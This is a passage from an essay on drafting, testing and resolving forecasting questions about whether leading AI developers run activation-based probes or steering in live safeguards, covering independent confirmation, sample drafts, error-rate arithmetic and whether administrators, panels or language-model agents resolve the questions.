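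The embedded programmes share no such rule. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

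Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helps OpenAI build a probe, it can't also confirm that probe as a third party. An interpretability company also benefits when developers appear to rely on interpretability, even if it didn't work on the safeguard.

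AB 1405 has good rules for such cases, and an author can use them before they take effect. Auditors may not evaluate a system that they materially designed or operated. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

A developer with a veto over publication could suppress an evaluator's finding that the developer's "probe" reads only text, but it couldn't easily make an honest evaluator affirm that the classifier reads activations. A confirmation therefore keeps most of its value as evidence even if the developer had to approve it, whereas a resolver can infer little from an evaluator's silence.

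Independence probably matters less here than when an evaluator judges whether a model is safe, because an evaluator has hardly any room to favour a client when reporting where a classifier gets its input. For this question, it is harder to find a third party with access than an independent one.

### Would YES depend on the auditors?

The obvious objection to a confirmation clause is that forecasters would be predicting what auditors get to see rather than what developers adopt. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report live probes, and no published outside confirmation of any of them is known. Suppose each has a 40% chance of getting one by the end of 2028, independently of the others. The probability that at least two do is

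3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

A question requiring two confirmed developers would then have a 35% chance of resolving YES, even though all three probes were already running when it opened.

A strict clause seems likely to cause more errors than it prevents even for steering, which no developer is known to use in a live safeguard. Suppose there is a 20% chance that two developers adopt steering, and that each would again have a 40% chance of confirmation. Both would be confirmed only 16% of the time, so the clause would cause a false NO with probability 0.2 × 0.84 ≈ 0.17. It would prevent more errors than that only if, without adoption, there were more than a 21% chance (0.17/0.8) that false descriptions would satisfy the mechanism clause at two developers. The actual chance seems much lower. Vague wording is common, but two companies would have to invent specific accounts of their own safeguards.

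The objection holds against a clause that requires confirmation, but it is much weaker if confirmation is one of several accepted kinds of evidence. An auditor's report can then help a real probe qualify when its developer published too little, and the lack of a report does not count against a probe.

A draft set of forecasting questions about cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells, addresses a similar difficulty. One question asks whether ground chicken with at least 10% cultivated cells will be available in mainstream shops in a G20 country by 2035. Shoppers can't see that percentage, so the listed resolution sources are the product label plus independent confirmation, for example from the trade press or an academic publication. Regulators' approval documents also count. Where the law doesn't require producers to disclose the percentage, a third-party audit or investigative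 reporting is enough.

The draft has two weaknesses to avoid. Its main criteria accept a percentage stated on the label, in company documents or by a credible analyst, so the label alone satisfies them, and a resolver with no confirmation would have to decide which part of the draft to follow. A trade magazine could also "confirm" the percentage by copying it from the label. A stricter question in the set, on whole cultivated shrimp tails, does not accept the manufacturer's own report as sufficient. But a sceptic may be able to buy the shrimp and have a laboratory examine it, which nobody can do with a developer's classifier.

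### A confirmation clause

The following wording makes confirmation an alternative to the developer's own description, and lets an outside finding overrule that description:

*A safeguard counts if the developer's description satisfies the mechanism clause, or if an acceptable confirmer publicly affirms the following sentence or its equivalent: "We inspected the code and configuration in use, and records of the safeguard's operation. Part of it takes as input, or overwrites, activations of the model serving the user, in the pass that serves that user, and the result can change what ordinary users receive." A developer's description does not count if an acceptable confirmer reports, after such an inspection, that it is false.*

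*Acceptable confirmers are public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI and the EU AI Office; auditors appointed under a law that requires independent audits; and organisations with access to the developer's internal systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. An organisation does not qualify if it helped to build the safeguard, if it or the developer has a financial interest in the other, or if the two have significant business together apart from the assessment.*

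An author interested only in probes or only in steering should again delete the other verb. The acknowledgements in *Constitutional Classifiers++* don't satisfy the wording, because they mention only red teaming. Accenture doesn't qualify while its joint business with Anthropic continues. METR and the Illinois auditors can qualify even if the developer redacts their reports, provided the affirmed sentence remains. If a redaction removes that sentence, the resolver shouldn't guess what it said. An attestation that OpenAI gives Apollo counts as OpenAI's own description, so it has to satisfy the mechanism clause.

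Under this version, a false description still produces a false YES if no qualified outsider inspects the system, or if one does but can't publish the result. The author can make this slightly less likely by accepting reports published up to June 30, 2029, provided they concern a safeguard that was live by the end of 2028. That leaves time for the first Illinois audits, and for an evaluator and a developer to settle disputes over redactions. The report should give the date of the inspection, because a safeguard examined in March 2029 may not have been running in December 2028.

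## Drafting, testing and resolving a complete question

The clauses on mechanism, layers and confirmation still have to fit into one question that people can forecast and somebody can resolve. The invented question is meant to establish whether two leading developers rely on the internal workings of models in public use, which is called adoption here. All three drafts below are meant to detect adoption, but they require different evidence.

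### Three drafts

The word "leading" must first be replaced with a list of laboratories or a definition. A list is easy to apply, but Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that an upstart may overtake the listed laboratories, or that the list may omit important Chinese ones. His definition covers any laboratory that, in the last two years, has performed a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest so far. This accommodates newcomers, but the resolver needs good records of the largest training runs, and these may not exist in future, so a list is safer for a question that lasts only two years.

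The start date matters too. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already introduced one, and the question resolved as ambiguous. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already report live probes, so the drafts cover only cards and models released on or after January 1, 2027.

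All three drafts use the following terms.

> The developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, including any company that takes one of them over. Two developers that merge count as one. The period runs from January 1, 2027 through December 31, 2028, in UTC. A "card" is the system card or model card that a developer publishes with a new model or, if it stops publishing cards, the document that replaces them. If a developer edits a card, the version online 30 days after first publication counts. If that version is no longer online, the resolver uses a copy from the Internet Archive or another public archive. A developer meets a condition only if the published evidence shows that it does. The question resolves YES if at least two developers qualify, and NO otherwise.

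**Draft A, keywords only**

> *Will the safeguards chapters of two named developers' cards mention interpretability, probes or steering at least three times by the end of 2028?*
>
> A developer qualifies if "interpretability", "probe", "probes" and "steering" appear at least three times in total in one card from the period, in the top-level chapter that covers safeguards against misuse. Capitalisation does not matter. Headings, tables of contents and reference lists do not count. The words count whether or not they describe a tool in use.

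**Draft B, keywords and a stated mechanism**

> *By the end of 2028, will two named developers describe an interpretability tool, probe or steering method that works on their model's activations?*
>
> A developer qualifies if, in one card from the period, it applies the word "interpretability", "probe" or "steering" to a tool it has used, and states that the tool reads or overwrites activations of the model the card covers. Tools that work only on text, tools that read the activations of a separate classifier, plans for future work, and descriptions of other people's research do not count.

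**Draft C, mechanism, layer and live use**

> *By the end of 2028, will two named developers run a live safeguard that uses the activations of the model serving the user?* A developer qualifies if, during the period, a safeguard on a model that it first released to the public in the period meets four conditions: (1) part of the safeguard takes as input, or overwrites, activations of the model serving the user, in the pass that serves that user; (2) those activations come from at least one layer before the last; (3) the result can block, pause, replace or redirect the response, or trigger a further check that can, and in some exchanges a different internal signal would lead to a different action; and (4) this happens on ordinary users' traffic. The evidence must be published by June 30, 2029, and can be the developer's own statements in cards, papers or posts, or a public statement by an independent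 organisation that has inspected the code and configuration in use and records of the safeguard's operation. The resolver may combine the developer's statements if they clearly describe the same safeguard. The organisation's statement can establish any condition that the developer left out, and prevails if it contradicts the developer. An organisation is independent if it did not help to build the safeguard, neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other, and they have no other significant business together. The name of the safeguard does not matter. Text classifiers, chain-of-thought monitors, instructions added to a prompt, ordinary training, pre-release audits, silent trials and safeguards that cover only the developer's staff do not count. If a description has two reasonable readings, the resolver chooses the one that better fits the question's purpose, which is to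 learn whether safeguards on public models depend on what happens inside those models.

Draft A needs its last sentence because Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* treats a question as being about the true answer, and the named source as only a way to find it, unless the author stresses otherwise. An administrator could reasonably apply that default to a keyword question and start asking what the safeguards really do.

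In Draft C the author does want the true answer, so relying on a single source would be risky. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a set date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department declined, calling such details a matter of national intelligence, and the market resolved NO. AI developers may be just as unwilling to discuss a safeguard, so Draft C also accepts a statement from someone who has inspected it.

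Metaculus can resolve a question as Ambiguous when the available material lacks the information the question asks for. A card that mentioned a "safety probe" but not its input could lead to that result, so the rule for silence says that such a safeguard doesn't count. This tilts the question towards NO, which Metaculus accepts in some circumstances if the question has a clear route to both answers.

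### The same cases under each draft

The table applies the drafts to eight hypothetical cases. In each row, two of the named developers publish a card describing that case and nothing else relevant. The keywords appear three times in the safeguards chapter, except in the row where the card contains none.

| Case | Adoption? | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier renamed "safety probe", input not stated | No | **False YES** | NO | NO |
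| Token mentions in three sentences about future research | No | **False YES** | NO | NO |
| Pre-release audit with a probe on the model's activations | No | **False YES** | **False YES** | NO |
| Silent trial of a probe on real traffic | No | **False YES** | **False YES** | NO |
| Live ensemble of a probe and a text classifier, intermediate layer stated | Yes | YES | YES | YES |
| Live probe, layer undisclosed | Yes | YES | YES | **False NO**, unless an outsider confirms the layer |
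| Live "activation classifier", intermediate layer stated, no keyword in the card | Yes | **False NO** | **False NO** | YES |
| Text classifier falsely described as a live probe on a middle layer | No | **False YES** | **False YES** | **False YES**, unless an outsider inspects it |

Draft C is right in six cases, Draft B in four and Draft A in two. These totals are a poor basis for choosing a draft because some cases are much more common than others. The usual case in 2026 was a live probe with an undisclosed layer, so Draft C would probably have resolved NO that year even though three companies reported live probes. Deleting condition 2 fixes this without causing a mistake in any other case in the table.

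Draft B would probably have resolved NO for 2026 as well, because OpenAI calls its tool an "activation classifier" and Google describes its live probes in a paper. The keyword requirement excludes OpenAI's tool. An author who requires a mechanism can safely drop the keywords, since the mechanism requirement already excludes the renamed classifier and the token mentions.

Without condition 2, though, Draft C could resolve as YES within months because of probes already in use. An author who wants the outcome to be uncertain can limit the question to steering by deleting "takes as input, or" from condition 1 and changing "uses" in the headline to "overwrites".

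The table gives one reading of the drafts, and other people may read them differently. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes one check for ambiguity, which is whether ten people who looked at the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome. Before a question opens, its author can run a smaller version of this check by giving the draft and the eight cases, without the answers, to three people who did not help write it. If they disagree about a case, she rewrites the relevant clause. She can also offer a reward for finding a loophole, as Polymarket has done with bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in resolution criteria.

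### What a forecast on each draft would mean

Suppose that adoption has a probability of 0.30. A loose question, in the style of Draft A, catches 95% of real cases and wrongly resolves YES in 40% of the others. A strict question, in the style of Draft C, catches 60% of real cases and wrongly resolves YES in 3% of the others. All these numbers are invented. The probabilities of YES are then

loose: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.285 + 0.280 = 0.565

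strict: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.180 + 0.021 = 0.201

The first term in each line is the part of the probability of YES that comes from real adoption. Dividing it by the total gives the probability of real adoption given a YES resolution, for example 0.285/0.565 ≈ 0.50. The same method works for NO.

| | Loose question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of YES | 0.565 | 0.201 |
| Probability of adoption, given YES | 0.50 | 0.90 |
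| Probability of adoption, given NO | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a wrong resolution | 0.295 | 0.141 |

A forecaster who knows all this and believes adoption has a 30% chance should answer 56.5% to the loose question and 20.1% to the strict one. Someone who saw only the two headlines would think forecasters had changed their minds. Neither number is a forecast of adoption, because each also includes the chance that the question's resolution won't match whether adoption happened.

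A reader can recover the forecast of adoption if she knows the error rates. With c as the share of real cases that a question catches and f as the share of other cases in which it wrongly resolves YES,

P(adoption) = (P(YES) − f)/(c − f)

For the loose question this gives (0.565 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.30, which is correct. But nobody knows f that precisely. If the reader assumed f was 0.30 instead of 0.40, she would get 0.41 from the same forecast. The strict question's estimate depends on its catch rate, which is also uncertain. If she assumed the question caught 50% of real cases instead of 60%, she would get 0.36.

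Which question is better depends on the decision it will inform, though Sempere complains that forecasting questions about AI have rarely been linked to specific decisions. A foundation that wants to fund work on tools only if developers have not adopted them needs to trust a NO. The loose question suits it, because a NO leaves only a 3% chance of adoption. A journalist who plans to report that developers have adopted the tools needs to trust a YES. She should use the strict question, because she would be wrong about half the time if she relied on a YES to the loose one.

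If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the choice depends on how likely adoption is. With probability p of adoption, the loose question resolves wrongly with probability 0.40 − 0.35p, and the strict question with probability 0.03 + 0.37p. The strict question is therefore less likely to resolve wrongly when p is below about 0.51, and the loose question is less likely to when p is above that. At p = 0.90, the loose question resolves wrongly 8.5% of the time and the strict one 36% of the time, almost always because it misses real adoption. This makes a strict question a poor way to ask about something that most developers already do.

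### Administrator, panel or language model

Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus, and a question's author cannot give that authority to herself or to a vote among forecasters. This works well for Draft A if the answer is YES, because an administrator only has to find two qualifying cards, but to resolve it as NO she has to check every card. If the five developers published 60 cards in two years and each took a minute to check, she would need an hour, well over the roughly 15 minutes that Metaculus normally allows. Forecasters can do much of the searching, since anyone who has predicted YES has a reason to post the passages that prove it.

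Draft C requires more judgement, because someone has to decide what a vague phrase refers to or whether two documents describe the same safeguard. A named panel, which Metaculus calls a Resolution Council, suits this work better than a busy administrator. The author could appoint an interpretability researcher, an engineer who has worked on deployed classifiers and an experienced forecaster, none with ties to the five developers. The criteria should provide for replacements in case a panel member is unavailable in 2029.

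If a panel resolves the question, forecasters have to predict its decisions as well as the event. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that this can make a question less interesting, and that people who fear a corrupt arbiter may stay away. These problems are small if people can tell how the arbiter will decide. A panel could become more predictable by publishing its answers to the eight test cases before forecasting begins.

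Language models are the cheapest resolvers. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, used them to both write and resolve questions. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Agents, which are language models that can search the web and take several steps on their own, wrote 14,073 questions from these texts. Other agents kept only the questions that they rated "great" for both quality and clarity and were nearly certain an agent could resolve. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

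In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties. An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had made four mistakes in the sample. It resolved one question YES that should have been NO and one NO that should have been YES, and it failed to annul two others. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

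The result is impressive for clear questions, but the study didn't test disputes like those in the table. The filters had removed questions that seemed unclear. The 12 topic groups include court cases, hurricanes and diplomacy over Gaza, but none is about AI. One expert supplied the correct answers, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would have disagreed. The agents also had instructions to be "extremely literal", and such a resolver would wrongly resolve Draft A as YES in the case of the renamed classifier.

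Draft A needs literal resolution, and one of the 1,499 questions, on whether a main decision at the COP30 climate conference would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels", closely resembles it. Several of the weaknesses that Bosse and colleagues found would still matter for system cards. Agents had trouble extracting specific values from long PDF documents, and system cards can run to hundreds of pages. The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened when nobody would have reported it. The Gemini agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source, and on their own would not have annulled any question.

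The choice of model also mattered. For a question about what a government web page had listed during a certain period, Opus 4.5 sometimes retrieved archived copies, while Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page and relied on its "last updated" date. An agent that checked only the current version of an edited system card could miss a passage that the developer had withdrawn. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but better searching doesn't clarify a vague sentence in a card.

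Models may be worse at writing questions than at resolving clear ones. In Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, forecasters used a detailed prompt to ask ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for questions on Russia's war in Ukraine. They concluded that these systems have a very long way to go. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. This is consistent with Bosse and colleagues' results, since their system discarded most of the questions it wrote. Even after that filtering, outside forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

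For Draft C, a model could sensibly collect the evidence for people to judge. The model reads every card and, for each developer and condition, copies out the relevant passage or reports that it found none. Bosse and colleagues also had their agents record the reasoning step most likely to be wrong. The panel could start with those steps, and it should check a few of the "none found" entries by hand.

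### When letter and intention conflict

Suppose Draft A is open and two developers rename their text classifiers "safety probes" in 2028. Their cards easily reach three mentions. The question must resolve YES as written, although everyone agrees that no developer has adopted anything new.

One argument for following intention is that people who use forecasts want an answer to the question the author had in mind, and no author can foresee every loophole. Accounting standards have the same problem. American standards rely heavily on detailed rules, which firms can exploit until somebody adds another rule. International standards rely more on principles, such as giving an accurate picture of a company's finances, which can cover violations that nobody anticipated. A question about whether the US Senate will pass one particular gun bill has the weakness of a detailed rule, because it resolves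 NO if the same provisions become law as part of another bill.

One argument for resolving a question by its letter is that the forecasters may be hundreds of strangers who share only its text. A detail that one of them considers a technicality may be the reason another chose 80% rather than 40%. If a resolver can overrule the text, forecasters have to guess when she will. Some will decide that the risk isn't worth it, even if her judgment would give the right answer more often than following the text. Asking about "a bill such as" the gun bill would follow the intention more closely, but forecasters would then argue about how similar another bill has to be.

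One commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the answer most people think is right, because of what they agree is a technicality. The commenter also thinks the average Manifold question is far too vague, but warns that many people would never ask a question if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires.

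A workable compromise is to follow the text when it is clear and to use the author's intention to choose between readings when it is not. People will disagree about what is clear, but the compromise still settles most of the test cases. Draft A clearly resolves YES for the renamed classifiers, and its author has to accept that. In Draft C, "Claude's internal activations" has two possible readings, and the question's purpose favours the one that refers to the model serving the user. Draft C states its purpose in the resolution criteria because a statement in the background section normally isn't binding on Metaculus. If a card doesn't mention the input at all, the purpose can't settle the question, because there are no readings to choose between.

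Annulling a question is a third option, but resolvers should use it sparingly. Forecasters lose the work they have put in, and the author gets no answer. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question isn't, or when events overturn one of its assumptions. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts themselves are unclear. For Draft C, this suggests the following:

- If one independent inspector reports that a safeguard reads activations, another reports that it doesn't, and the answer depends on that safeguard, the question resolves as Ambiguous.
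- If most developers move to a kind of model that has no layers, the question has lost an assumption and the resolver should annul it.
- If a developer publishes nothing about a safeguard, the rule for silence applies, so there is no reason to annul.
- If the text is clear but the result is embarrassing, the resolver should follow the text. Annulling would take points from the forecasters who had read it most carefully.

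If an author discovers a loophole while the question is open, it is better to ask the platform to close the question early and score it by its original text than to wait for an embarrassing resolution. The author can then open a new question with better wording.

### Several linked questions

The author can also ask both a loose question and a strict one, with others in between. Sempere recommends this for vague concepts and credits it to *Future Indices*, a report by the think tank CSET. Several overlapping questions together can capture such a concept better than any one of them.

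Four questions would be enough for the invented example. Each asks whether at least two of the five developers meet a condition by the end of 2028, and a developer that meets a later condition automatically meets the earlier ones. The probabilities in the table are also invented, and they apply if steering counts as a tool but probes do not.

| Question | Condition | Probability of YES | Drop from the row above |
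|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | A card uses one of the keywords | 0.90 | |
| Mechanism | The developer states that a tool it has used changes its model's activations | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Live use | The developer describes such a tool in a live safeguard | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Confirmed live use | An independent organisation has inspected the safeguard and confirms it | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Each drop is also a probability. The first, 30%, is the chance that two developers will use the words but fewer than two will state a mechanism. This is the best measure of how far a mention is only a label, though it also includes real tools that developers describe too vaguely. The next 25% covers tools that stay in research, audits or silent trials. The last 25% covers live safeguards that nobody outside the developer has confirmed, so it depends mostly on how much access inspectors get.

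If the first two questions resolve YES and the others NO, the author learns that developers built the tools but have not reported using them in live safeguards. A single NO on Draft C could mean the same thing, or that no developer had tried steering at all.

Metaculus can put such questions on one page as a question group. It scores each one separately and doesn't require the forecasts to be consistent with each other. Under these conditions, live use can't be more probable than mechanism, so if forecasters gave it a higher probability, the author would know that some of them had misread the criteria. She could also create a conditional pair, in which forecasters give the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. With the invented numbers, the probability of live use given a mention is 0.35/0.90 ≈ 0.39, so a mention alone would be fairly weak evidence of live use.

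The main drawback of asking four similar questions is the attention they require. They take longer to write and resolve, and Sempere admits that forecasters may find such a bundle dull. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* adds that forecasters may skip some of the questions, leaving fewer people working on each. If the author can ask only one question about an event she thinks is unlikely, Draft C without its layer condition is the best of the three drafts. If she can ask two, she should add the mention question, because the gap between the two forecasts shows how far mentions of interpretability have outpaced its use.

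### A checklist for the question writer

- Write down the event you care about in one sentence that contains none of the keywords.
- Check whether the event has already happened.
- Name the developers, and give the start and end dates with a time zone.
- Describe what the tool takes as input or changes, and in which model. Let the developer call it anything.
- State whether audits, training, silent trials and internal use count.
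- Ask for a layer only if developers already publish that detail, or if you are willing to get a NO because they don't.
- Accept outside confirmation as evidence, but don't require it.
- Specify which version of a document counts, where to look if it disappears, and what happens if a developer publishes nothing.
- Put the purpose of the question in the resolution criteria, and make the headline claim no more than the criteria do.
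- Try the draft on real system cards and on the eight test cases, with readers who didn't help to write it.
- Estimate how often the question would resolve YES without the event, and NO despite it. If you can't live with those errors, rewrite it before anyone forecasts.
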